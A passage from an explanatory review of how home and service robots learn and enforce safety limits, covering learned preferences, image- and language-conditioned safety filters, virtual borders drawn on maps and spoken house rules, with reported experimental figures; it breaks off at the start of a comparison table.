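The rule did much better with CQL. With IQL the counts were 27 collisions against 34, a difference that could easily be chance. With TD3BC, the human labels led to slightly fewer collisions, but the robot often ran out of time. The test also favours the rule, because it measures collisions and progress, which the rule puts first. It did not measure whether the robot's behaviour felt acceptable to people. The researchers also showed a real TurtleBot4 reaching its goal among five pedestrians, but they do not report how many attempts it made.

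Collecting real preferences on a similar scale is possible but laborious. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) had eight people compare paths drawn onto camera images, producing more than 1.1 million comparisons. Two people judged each scene and agreed 79.3% of the time, so a reward trained on everyone's answers can at best represent a typical opinion.

Training on that typical opinion still improved the robots. In 135 trials with a four-legged robot among pedestrians, the average success rate rose from 20% to 56% when the researchers used a reward learned from the comparisons. Collisions and safety interventions fell from about 0.96 to 0.21 per run. Each combination of place and method had only five trials, though, and one of the retrained policies still averaged 1.1 collisions or interventions per run in a glass-walled corridor. The robot had no other system for avoiding obstacles,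 so these figures measure the effect of learned preferences alone.

### Unfamiliar homes, children and pets

A robot that learned in one place may not recognise the same danger in another. Peng and colleagues describe only one corridor for their avoidance tests. They suspect that the imitating policy relied on image details that change with the light, and a policy trained on takeovers in a single hallway could do the same. The evidence for HALO is stronger here because its developers tested it in places and on a robot absent from the training data.

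A new robot can cause similar problems in a familiar home. When He and colleagues changed the simulated robot's movement and camera, for example by altering the camera's focal length by 20%, FlowPilot's success rate fell from 42% to 29% on one modified robot and 24% on another. After training on takeovers collected with each of these robots, it rose to 44% and 35%. A program performed the takeovers, and the researchers recorded tens of thousands of steps for each robot. The results suggest starting with a policy trained in many places and then correcting it in the home with the robot that will work there, though a family would need a method that learns from far fewer corrections.

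Children are harder to detect because the data contain fewer of them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight programs that detect pedestrians in street pictures. On average, their miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) suggests several reasons. Children are a minority of the population and are often at school when researchers take pictures. They also look smaller in pictures, and they run, play and bend down more than adults.

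These programs work on streets, and PVP4Real avoids people without a separate detector, so the figure does not apply directly to it. But the same causes apply to a robot that has practised only with adults walking down a corridor. A toddler sitting on the floor looks very different, and none of the robot tests described here reports trials with children. The 14% bound comes from twenty clean trials with adults, so it does not apply to toddlers.

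Pets raise the same difficulty. FlowPilot's recordings include some animals, but He and colleagues do not report separate results for them. Chen and colleagues' real robot detected pedestrians by finding legs in lidar measurements, a method that may not recognise a sleeping cat. The cat is also unlikely to step aside, whereas SPLC's simulated pedestrians were programmed to avoid collisions.

Parents could partly fill this gap by placing a large doll or a stuffed dog in different rooms and positions, which would at least give the robot examples at the right height. Letting a partly trained robot drive towards their child until someone takes over would not be safe. A separate stop that reacts to any object at close range would protect the child without having to recognise her, provided its sensors cover the space down to the floor.

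## Forbidding what a picture or a sentence describes

A robot that stops when anything comes close can avoid hitting a child, but it can still spill hot soup on her. People can easily recognise a spill in a picture, but it is hard to write a formula for one because it depends on the liquid, the bowl and how fast the robot tilts it. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user instead supplies an image of an unwanted state, and the robot avoids similar states without retraining.

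AnySafe produces a safety filter rather than a reward like the one HALO learned from camera images, so progress towards a goal cannot outweigh the limit.

### From a picture to a forbidden state

AnySafe starts with a world model, which compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state* z. In a test with a simulated car, it compressed an image of about 49,000 numbers to 544. The world model also learns from recordings to predict how z changes after each action, so a program can try actions without moving the real robot.

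The program compresses the user's picture in the same way and compares the result with the robot's current state. It uses *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Agrawal and colleagues found that raw latent states made this comparison unreliable. They therefore trained a small extra network, the *failure projector*, to keep only the features that matter for the limit. The margin of a state is then

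ℓ(z) = −similarity(z, picture)

and the state counts as forbidden if ℓ(z) is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.7, for example, the robot must avoid every state whose similarity to the picture is 0.7 or more.

To choose δ, a person labels pairs of images by whether they show the same unwanted state. Conformal prediction, the method behind Feldman and colleagues' drone alarm, then finds a threshold at which a chosen share of the matching pairs, such as 90%, are recognised.

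Reinforcement learning comes last and takes place entirely inside the world model. The program repeatedly picks a random image from its recordings, treats it as forbidden and learns to avoid it. By the time a user supplies a picture, the program has practised with many others.

### Acting before the soup spills

A filter that waits until the robot reaches a forbidden state is useless, as the braking example in the hallway showed. The program therefore learns a *safety value*, V, which is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does its best to stay safe. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the underlying equation:

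V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and "max" means that the robot picks the action leading to the best s′. The safety value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the robot can reach in the next step. If the threshold is zero, a negative value means that a violation has become unavoidable.

Suppose a robot is carrying a bowl of soup and can be in three states:

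| State | Margin now, ℓ | What the robot can still do | Safety value, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl is level | 0.8 | Keep it level, or tilt it until it tips | min(0.8, 0.8) = 0.8 |
| The bowl is tipping over | 0.3 | Nothing that stops the fall | min(0.3, −1) = −1 |
| The soup has spilled | −1 | Nothing that undoes the spill | −1 |

While the bowl is tipping over but no soup has left it, the margin is still positive. A filter that checked only the margin would allow the robot to tilt the bowl, then intervene when it was too late to prevent a spill. A filter that checks V blocks the tilt while the bowl is still level.

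Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so an hour of good service could make up for one spill. This equation scores only the worst moment, so later success can't improve the result.

In practice the program learns V from a discounted version of the equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

Discounting guarantees a single solution, but here too it makes distant violations look less serious. Suppose a spill has become unavoidable and the margin stays at 0.3 until it happens. With γ = 0.85, V is just below zero nine steps before the spill but +0.04 ten steps before it, so at ten steps the filter would classify the state as safe. Agrawal and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training, which almost removes this effect.

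When the robot is working, the filter predicts the state each proposed action would lead to. If V in that state is above δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a backup policy, which the program learned together with V, takes over. Agrawal and colleagues prove that changing δ after training has the same effect as retraining with a new threshold, provided the program has learned V perfectly. A household could therefore enlarge or shrink a limit at any time.

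### A simulated car and a table of chocolates

The simulated car drove at a constant one metre per second in a three-metre square and could only steer. Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter with 50 pictures, each showing the car in a place it had to avoid. They also started the backup policy from 250 states in which a perfect driver could still have stayed safe.

| Filter | Balanced accuracy in judging states | Starts from which the car stayed safe |
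|---|---|---|
| Knows the car's exact position, adjustable limit | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Uses images, one fixed limit | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe (uses images, adjustable limit) | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the failure projector | 75.5% | 83.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which the filter recognises safe states and unsafe ones. Making the limit adjustable reduced accuracy only slightly here, though the researchers tested the fixed filter only on the limit it had learned. The backup policy still failed from 19 of the 250 starts.

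The real robot, a fixed Franka Research 3 arm, swept chocolates across a table with a brush while a camera filmed from the side. Its world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 1,000 of which contained random movements. A picture of chocolates in one part of the table specified where the robot must not sweep them. A person steered the arm remotely and could move it freely until the chocolates came close to the forbidden area, when the filter intervened.

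To compare AnySafe with an earlier method, LatentSafe, the researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that headed for forbidden areas. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden position in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. LatentSafe used a separate filter for each of three fixed areas and often failed when a picture showed some other position. In one test, where the forbidden area lay between two of the fixed ones, AnySafe classified it as unsafe but none of LatentSafe's filters did.

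These results show that a picture can limit *where* things may go. Neither test involved spilling, and Agrawal and colleagues report no trial in which lay users chose the pictures.

### What one picture leaves open

Suppose a parent shows the robot a picture of milk spilled on a rug. From the picture alone, the robot can't tell whether the parent means that no liquid should get on the rug, that the robot should never tip a carton, or that it should stay away from the rug altogether.

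AnySafe determines what a picture can forbid before the user is involved. For the robot arm, Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector with the positions of objects in the image, so a picture can only mean "no objects here", not "don't touch chocolate" or "don't sweep so fast". To let pictures forbid spilling, an engineer would have to train another projector with labels about spilling.

In the car test, when the researchers based the whole filter on the projected features, the car stayed safe from only 50.4% of the starts, because the projector had kept the car's position but dropped its heading. The complete system avoids this by using the projector only to measure similarity, but a feature that the projector drops still can't become part of a limit.

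Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the world model was trained on the forbidden image, or one like it, so somebody must have recorded a spill before a family can forbid one. A phone photograph taken from the other side of the kitchen may not work either, because the robot's camera never records the room from there.

### Naming the object in a sentence

People can use a sentence to tell a robot which object matters. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle" for a simulated robot arm. A large pretrained model combines the camera images, the instruction and the arm's position into one list of 2,048 numbers. Because the list includes the instruction, the filter can give the same scene a different safety value when the instruction changes.

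A filter could appear to obey such a rule by avoiding everything. To check for this, the researchers put two objects in each scene and named only one. A controller that ignored the rule drove the arm towards the named object in one run and towards the harmless one in another.

| Task and objects | Hit the named object | Touched the harmless object |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbing, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
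| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Grabbing, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

In the grabbing task with familiar objects, the filter clearly distinguished between the two, but it still let the arm hit the named object about one time in four. That would be unacceptable if the object were a pan of hot oil. With new objects, the difference almost disappeared. If each figure comes from 50 scenes, as in the researchers' main test, the difference between 52% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

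In the main test, the filter also made the robot worse at its tasks. In the grabbing task, it reduced collisions with named objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but task completion fell from 100% to 40%. In the wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the arm wiped away about 6% of the dirt, compared with 62% without the filter. A version of the filter that received exact object positions from the simulator reduced wiping collisions to 48%, which means that much of the difficulty in that task came from interpreting the images.

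Recordings of the failures support this. The arm often overlapped an object in the camera image, and without depth information the filter couldn't determine whether they were touching or one was behind the other. When two named objects stood close together, the arm sometimes avoided one and hit the other. In other runs it jittered in front of an obstacle and got no further.

The filter did better at a stacking task in which each sentence named the block to pick up next. With three blocks, the arm picked up only correct ones in 80% of runs, and in 82% when some blocks had new colours. When a sentence named a "cube" of a certain colour but the only object of that colour was a cylinder, the arm still picked up only objects of the right colour in 64% of runs. Such guessing is fairly harmless in a stacking game, but if a parent at home forbids the blue cup and the robot sees only a blue bowl,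 it should probably leave the bowl alone and ask.

Programs that learn from sentences also need a signal that a rule has been broken. Tabbara and colleagues used distances from the simulator for this. They also tested whether any of eleven models that interpret images and text could detect violations instead, using 250 pictures of violations and 250 of harmless scenes. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the violations and 95% of the harmless scenes. Four models recognised at most 2% of the violations. A program that learned "don't spill" from these models' classifications would therefore learn that many spills are acceptable.

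Speed would be another problem on a real arm. The filter took about 220 milliseconds to choose an action, but the controller was meant to receive one every 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused until each action was ready. A faster version, which switches directly to the backup policy, took only 43 milliseconds but completed fewer tasks in most settings.

### A stricter threshold and a hidden obstacle

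Neither a picture nor a sentence specifies how close is too close. In the car test, Agrawal and colleagues adjusted this distance by changing the labelled examples, while keeping the filter itself the same. When they labelled pairs of positions up to 30 centimetres apart as "the same", the car kept an average minimum distance of 38 centimetres from the forbidden position. When they raised the labelling limit to 40 and then 50 centimetres, the average minimum rose to 48 and then 57 centimetres.

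A family could provide this kind of label, since it only requires comparing two pictures. Conformal prediction needs at least nine matching pairs for a permitted miss rate of 10%. But its guarantee covers only the similarity score, not errors in the learned safety value, which Agrawal and colleagues assume to be small.

A lower miss rate also makes the robot more cautious. On the arm, reducing it from 10% to 1% made the filter step in earlier and leave a wider gap. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the drawbacks of such caution in a simulation. A ball had to roll through a U-shaped maze without touching the walls or a block whose position changed each time. One filter read the world model's latent state, as AnySafe's does. Another had a separate encoder, a network that compressed the camera images for safety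 alone.

| Permitted share of hazards missed | Safe actions refused, world model's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The first filter refused so many safe actions because the world model had retained almost no information about the block, even though the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

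At the 2% setting, this filter missed about 2% of all hazards, as intended, but it missed 15% of those that the block caused. The separate encoder reduced the 15% to 3%. It also let the ball reach 72% of the reachable goals, compared with 39% for the first filter. Training the world model with safety labels changed little.

This result comes from one simulated maze, and other world models may retain more visual information. But it shows why an overall miss rate can mislead a household. If the world model has left the cat out of its representation, a stricter threshold makes the robot refuse more harmless actions and may still leave the cat unprotected.

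### When the world model is wrong

Some dangers don't appear in the image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a simulated robot that has to cross a hot plate without overheating. In ordinary colour images, the robot looks burnt only after it leaves the plate, so the filter learned to stop the robot on the plate, where the damage stayed invisible. With an infrared camera, which shows heat directly, it learned to move the robot off quickly. A ceramic hob that is still hot after cooking would present a similar problem, because colour pictures wouldn't show the heat.

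The world model can also predict the wrong future. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this by treating uncertainty as a hazard in itself. The method uses several predictors, and the filter steers the robot away from states where their predictions differ too much.

That fails if all the predictors are wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) sent a simulated car into a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors' outputs still agreed, the filter detected nothing unusual, and the car hit an obstacle.

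Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. It calculates a distance q from the recent errors, then searches all latent states within q of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4 and the filter intervenes at 0.2. The robot may continue if recent predictions have been accurate, but if they have been poor, the wider search might reach a state with a value of 0.1, and the backup policy would take over.

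They tested this on a Franka arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded movements with four filters, sometimes adding a sudden jerk or delaying the camera images. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many would-be misses as the best rival filter.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the correction is reactive. The filter starts out cautious, but after that it becomes more careful only when a prediction has gone wrong. If the first wrong prediction is about a grandmother who suddenly steps sideways, the extra care may come too late to protect her.

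### Correcting a movement instead of taking over

Even a filter that judges every state correctly can keep a robot from finishing its task. When AnySafe rejects an action, it switches to the backup policy, which has learned only to stay safe, so the robot may put the bowl down and never serve the soup.

Nakamura and colleagues' filter, LatentCBF, uses a form of action projection instead, so it changes the proposed action as little as possible. It adapts a *control barrier function*, a standard tool for keeping machines within limits. Apart from a small allowance for errors, the rule is

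V after the action ≥ α × V now

where α is a number between 0 and 1, so the safety value may shrink only gradually. Suppose V is 0.8 and α is 0.85. The next action must then leave at least 0.68. If a quick tilt of the bowl would leave 0.5 and a slower one 0.7, the robot makes the slower tilt. A switching filter with a threshold of zero would allow the quick tilt, then take over completely once V had run out.

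This works only if V changes smoothly. An ordinary classifier jumps from "not spilled" to "spilled", so V hardly changes until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues trained the margin to fall gradually between the two, using the same yes-or-no labels. They also trained the program on the movements the robot makes during its task, because a program trained only on cautious movements performs poorly on others.

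Their hardware test did involve spilling. A Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles, and the researchers had deliberately taught it both safe and unsafe grips. In this test, the program learned the limit from labelled images of spills, and a user couldn't replace it with another picture. The researchers tested each filter in 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting the bag | Lifted it safely |
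|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot completed no more lifts than it did without one. LatentCBF raised the safe success rate from 38% to 80%. Most of that gain came from one starting position, where the robot spilled every time without the filter and succeeded every time with it. Sixty trials without a spill are still compatible with a spill rate of almost 5%, by the calculation used for the delivery robot's trials.

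From another starting position, the robot stalled in 60% of the trials even with LatentCBF. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the policy had been trained on one way of doing the job, and the filter sometimes moved the arm into situations outside that training, from which the policy could not continue.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) offers a remedy that changes the demonstrations from which the robot learns its task and leaves the filter alone. In the experiments, a Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Ordinary demonstrations all took the direct path, while varied ones took curved paths or went around or over an obstacle. The researchers used equal numbers of each and ran 20 trials per combination of task, policy and training data.

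With the filter on, one policy trained on ordinary demonstrations completed the task safely in 5% of trials, and another did so in 40%. Training on varied demonstrations raised these rates to between 65% and 90%. Without the filter, however, one of the policies trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of trials with familiar kinds of obstacle, and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

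The remedy suits manufacturers better than families, since each policy was trained on 200 demonstrations. It also hasn't been tested with learned filters. Huang and colleagues' filter draws egg-shaped boundaries around the obstacle and the gripper and keeps the two apart. This is possible because an obstacle has a shape and a position, which a spill that hasn't happened yet lacks.

### From a table to a hallway

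All the hardware results described here come from robot arms that handled sweets, a tomato and other small objects. The vehicles that had to avoid places or obstacles were only simulated. None of these experiments tested whether a robot avoids a person, and three differences could make avoiding a person harder.

AnySafe's equation averages over the possible futures that the world model predicts. Because people choose where they go, one of those futures may be a rare collision, which the average can hide. Suppose driving on leads to a safety value of 0.5 if the grandmother stands still and −1 if she steps forward, and there is a 90% chance that she stands still. The average is 0.35, so a filter with a threshold of zero lets the robot continue. A filter for use around people should use the worst plausible future instead of the average, as Cao and Bansal's filter does for errors in the world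 model. But if the filter treats every step a person could take as plausible, the robot may never enter the hallway.

A mobile robot's camera also moves with it. AnySafe's camera stood beside the table, so a forbidden arrangement of chocolates looked much the same every time. A picture of a robot too close to the grandmother shows her from one side, in one room and in one set of clothes. The projector's output would have to depend on her distance from the robot and not on these details.

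Finally, the world model needs recordings of the behaviour the robot should avoid. Researchers can push chocolates into the wrong corner as often as they need, but they can't have a robot bump into an elderly woman. They could use simulated people or padded dummies for such recordings, as long as the world model treats them the same as real people.

Before a robot moves, researchers could test whether it has learned the intended limit from a picture. Family members would choose the picture, and the program would then show them other scenes from their home and mark the ones it classifies as forbidden. Each disagreement would show something the picture had left unclear.

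## House rules drawn on a map or spoken

A line drawn around a rug shows that the rug itself is off limits, which a picture of milk on the rug leaves unclear. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019), in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, had people draw such lines on the floor with a laser pointer. A program then edits the map that the robot uses to plan its routes, so the robot learns nothing by trial. Owners can also state a limit in words, before the robot has done anything wrong.

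### A border in the robot's map

The map is a grid of squares 2.5 centimetres wide. For each square it stores the probability that something solid is there. A *virtual border* changes these values and has three parts:

1. A chain of points traces the border. It can form a closed shape, for example around a carpet, or stay open, in which case the program extends both ends until they meet a wall.
2. A *seed point* marks the side of the border that is off limits.
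3. An occupancy probability applies to that whole side. Sprute and colleagues set it to 100%, so the robot plans its routes as if the area were solid. They suggest that 75% could one day mean "avoid this area unless necessary".

At 100%, the border is a constraint, because no time saving can justify a route through something solid.

To create a border, the user says "define border" and draws the line with a laser, then says "define seed" and points at the forbidden side. Three ceiling cameras and one on the robot track the laser spot, and a screen shows the resulting map. For comparison, the researchers tested a version without the ceiling cameras and the screen, in which the robot had to follow the spot at 20 centimetres per second.

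Fifteen people aged 17 to 55 tried both versions in a laboratory furnished like a home. On average, they rated their experience with robots at 3.2 out of 5. The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the overlap between the drawn and intended zones by the total area the two covered together.

| Task | Successful runs, either version | Median accuracy, with ceiling cameras | Median accuracy, robot's camera only | Time saved by ceiling cameras |
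|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the robot out of a room | 93.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 2.8 times as fast |
| Keep it off a carpet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.9% | 2.2 times as fast |
| Confine it to a dirty corner | 86.7% | 87.8% | 90.6% | 2.2 times as fast |

The carpet measured 2 by 1.25 metres, so an accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to a border about 6 centimetres off on every side. The score doesn't show whether the border was too far out or too far in. That hardly matters for a carpet, but at the top of a staircase the owner should leave a generous margin.

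All eight failures in the 90 runs came from misplacing the seed point. Some participants didn't understand where to put it, and others weren't concentrating and noticed the mistake only afterwards. A seed point on the wrong side reverses the rule, so a robot that should stay out of the bedroom would treat the rest of the home as forbidden. The version with the screen had as many failures as the one without, so displaying the map did not prevent this error. The robot could instead state the result in words, such as "I will stay out of the bedroom", and ask for confirmation.

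The same team's *Virtual Borders* (2017) reports that drawing took 40 seconds on average with an augmented-reality tablet, 112 with a laser pointer and 129 with a visual marker. Practice also affects speed and accuracy. In *This Far, No Further* (2017), accuracy with the laser pointer was 18.2% lower when several people used it than in a test with a single user, and drawing took 33 seconds longer.

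A disadvantage of the ceiling cameras is that, as Sprute and colleagues point out, they rarely cover a whole home because of privacy concerns. Privacy is also one of the main reasons to ban a robot from a bedroom.

### Putting a price on a rule

Even a border that is exactly where the user put it can be a bad rule, for instance because it forces the robot into a long detour. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) tested a way to revise such rules. They had 31 people draw traffic rules for a transport robot in a simulated industrial site, including areas to avoid, speed limits and one-way roads. The program then showed each person up to 20 pairs of paths, and they picked the path they preferred from each pair. Each pair contained the best path so far and an alternative that might break some of the rules.

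The program gives each rule a weight w, measured in seconds. For a single avoid area, the cost of a path is

C = t + n × w

where t is the travel time and n is the number of steps the path takes inside the area. A person who prefers path A to path B reveals that A costs them no more than B:

t_A + n_A × w ≤ t_B + n_B × w

Suppose a family has marked the floor in front of the grandmother's armchair as an area to avoid. Path A goes around it and takes 60 seconds. Path B takes 45 seconds but includes three steps inside the area.

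- If the family chooses A, then 60 ≤ 45 + 3w, so w is at least 5 seconds per step.
- If the family chooses B, then 45 + 3w ≤ 60, so w is at most 5 seconds per step.

Before the first choice, the program uses such a high weight that the robot enters the area only if it has no other route. After the last choice, it adopts the highest weights that fit all the answers. If the family chose B, that single choice lowers the weight to 5 and turns the constraint into a penalty that saving time can outweigh. The robot will then also take two steps through the area on another trip if that saves 12 seconds, although nobody approved that trip.

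This method learns from human choices but isn't reinforcement learning, because the robot doesn't try out actions. Once it has learned the weights, an ordinary route planner uses them to find the best path.

Participants' first sets of rules for the same site ranged from 10 to 38 rules. With these rules, the robot's trips took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have without any. Participants then made choices about alternative paths, and 30 of the 31 accepted at least one. After these choices, the average ratio fell to 1.55 and its standard deviation fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The ratio fell most for the people whose rules had slowed the robot most.

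This convergence is partly built into the method. The program starts with the strictest weights and can only relax them, so the most restrictive rules have the most room to change. The ratio also measures only travel time, so two people whose rules now slow the robot equally may still disagree about which areas it should avoid.

### Correcting a mistake or giving up a limit

Showing someone the consequences of a rule can correct a mistake. An owner worried about one vase may close off a whole corridor without realising that the robot will then need four minutes to reach the kitchen. Once shown the detour, the owner could choose a smaller forbidden area that keeps the vase just as safe. Almost half of Wilde and colleagues' participants wanted to change their drawings during the comparisons, which suggests that they saw something in the paths they hadn't foreseen.

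The same comparison can lead people to give up a limit they need if it shows the benefit of breaking the rule but not the harm. The interface displayed both travel times and highlighted the broken rules, but not what breaking them would do to anyone, and in a simulated factory nobody could get hurt. A grandson at home would see that the robot could save 15 seconds by passing his grandmother's armchair, but not that she would grip the armrest. If he dropped the rule, he would be giving up a protection meant for her.

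The procedure itself favours loosening the rules. From the trips it considers, the program picks the one on which the alternative saves the most time, so the most tempting exceptions tend to come first. A careless "yes" also caps the weight, and later answers can't raise that cap. Four participants gave answers that no set of weights could fit. Others complained of having to choose the lesser of two evils, or rejected a path because it broke an important rule as well as a minor one, when they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone.

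Wilde and colleagues intended the method for optional rules, and it seems reasonable for those. But they didn't measure whether people later regretted their choices, so the faster trips don't show how many of the accepted violations corrected a mistake. Most participants also came from an engineering faculty, and ten had used the system before.

A home version could let the owner lock certain rules before the comparisons begin, and let them reject both paths if neither is acceptable. If the owner likes a shortcut through a forbidden area, the program could offer to shrink the area instead of lowering its weight, so the remaining area would still be a firm limit.

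### Extending a remark to new tasks

Many house rules concern activities rather than places. For *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each. For each task, the robot could act now, act later, remind the person to do it or leave it alone. One participant said that the robot "shouldn't ever operate the stove" because of the fire hazard. Another was happy for the robot to put away pots and pans, but not while the participant was asleep.

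Writing all this down as explicit rules would have taken an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 situations. Patel and Chernova's program, TAACo ("Task Adaptation using Abstract Concepts"), instead uses people's reasons to extend their answers to new tasks:

1. The language model GPT-4 scores how well each part of a task matches concepts such as "fragile" or "involves an open flame".
2. A small neural network, trained only on one person's answers, uses these scores and circumstances such as "user is asleep" to predict which of the four responses that person would want.
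3. Training also encourages the network to base each prediction on the reason the person gave.

TAACo uses supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. After 40 answers, it predicted the right response for 71% of new tasks. A program that applied earlier remarks as literal rules was right for about 46%, mostly because it did the task at once by default. When the researchers left out the training on reasons, TAACo's accuracy fell to 64%, so asking people why they object is worthwhile.

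Some of the remaining errors could do more harm than others. In 9% of cases, TAACo extended a permission too far, and the robot would have done something the person wanted to forbid or do themselves. One participant, for example, wanted the robot to leave their pet alone, but the answers used for training included nothing about grooming it. A similar problem arises with the stove, because TAACo's description of a task lists the objects involved but not their roles, so it can't fully distinguish pouring oil into a pan on the stove from turning the stove on.

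The 9% is a share of all tasks, not just the forbidden ones. If a third of the tasks were forbidden, the robot would carry out about 27% of the forbidden ones.

In most of the other errors, a ban was applied too broadly, and the robot skipped a task it should have done or reminded the person about. In one case, GPT-4 had linked pots with open flames, and TAACo decided to leave the pots and pans alone when it should only have waited until the person woke up. The owner would find the pots still on the counter and could correct the mistake with a remark. But the owner may discover a wrongly extended permission only after the robot has switched on the stove.

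The robot should therefore be more certain before acting than before skipping a task. Suppose a household considers one forbidden action as bad as 20 skipped chores. If p is the probability that a task is forbidden, the expected harm, measured in skipped chores, is 20p for acting and 1 − p for skipping. The robot should then act only if p is below 1/21, or about 5%. A program that picks the most likely response would act at much higher values of p. The robot could ask when it is unsure whether a task is allowed.

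TAACo's accuracy rose to 89% when concept scores were corrected to match people's own explanations. Newer language models would probably avoid mistakes like the one about pots, but some of the gap comes from personal preferences that even a better model couldn't infer without the person's input. For example, one participant trusted the robot to mix cake batter, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it alone.

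### Rules for certain times and situations

A border drawn on a map applies at all times, but a rule such as "no vacuuming while the baby sleeps" depends on the situation. *NORM-Nav* (2026) distinguishes rules that hold throughout a task from rules that a situation triggers, such as slowing down near a car. Other systems translate spoken rules into forms a robot can enforce. *Don't Do That!* (2025) turns them into code that removes forbidden positions from the robot's planning space, and *From Words to Safety* (2025) converts even vague requests, such as being careful near stairs, into distances or speeds for a safety filter.

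Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, added time limits and exceptions to such rules for warehouse robots. An operator can close an area for thirty minutes, or forbid a passage except during a fire alarm. A language model converts the sentence into a structured rule, and a separate program rejects the rule if it contains impossible values or contradictions. Accepted bans appear in the robot's map as obstacles. The map already contains named areas such as "Zone A", so the language model does not have to work out where they are.

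The researchers tested four small language models on 150 commands they had written, and each model converted between 107 and 142 of them exactly. Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.7% of the rules that the system accepted were wrong. Most of these 40 errors added a restriction or a required passage that nobody had asked for, but six dropped a requested ban on an area or a rule about avoiding people. The checking program can't detect a missing ban because the remaining rule is still valid. Chae and colleagues suggest showing people the rule next to their original sentence and asking them to confirm important changes, but they haven't tested either measure.

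A family could be surprised that an ordinary ban lasts only for the current errand unless the user makes it permanent or gives it a time limit. If a parent says, "Take this to the kitchen and stay out of the bedroom", the robot may enter the bedroom on its next trip. The bans also affect only the planned route, not the small movements the robot makes while following it, so it could cut across a corner of the bedroom while swerving around someone.

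Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, used spoken preferences to adjust a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning. One model describes the scene, including the room, lighting, objects and people. A second turns a user's remark into a written rule for that kind of scene, which the user can read and change. A third converts the relevant rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people and speed. The policy was trained with many combinations of these weights, so the robot's behaviour can change without retraining. Users cannot override collision avoidance.

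The researchers tested this on a real robot, with five runs for each setting. When a user asked it to stay far away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a home kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 metres in a supermarket. But in the kitchen, the robot averaged 1.94 metres even when asked for a short route, so the increase there may have had little to do with the request for distance. An average also doesn't show the closest the robot came to anyone, which is what a distance limit is meant to control. And because the user's wish becomes a weight, the user can't set a fixed limit such as "never closer than one metre".

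The language models are also slow, taking an average of 9.6 seconds to describe a new scene and another 3.3 to choose the four numbers. At its usual speed in the kitchen, the robot would travel about three metres in that time, almost the whole test route, while still following the rules for the previous scene. The robot could also apply the wrong rule if the first model missed a person. In a separate study, 24 people rated how easy the written rules were to interpret. Those from the better of two language models scored 6.35 out of 7, but the participants didn't see a robot follow them.

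Newer models are much better at following stated rules. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated household robot. One set of 100 episodes covered a family's own customs. GPT-4o, one of the models that Sethuraman and colleagues had used, passed 37% of these, while six more recent models passed between 77% and 87%. When the researchers reversed some of the rules, for example by having children served before their elders, the models followed the reversed rules in 56 of 57 cases, so they seem to follow the family's rules and not just common customs.

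### Drawing compared with speaking

The tests used different tasks and measures, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The tests do show what each method requires users to do and which rules it can express.

| Method | Precision | Effort | Circumstances it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
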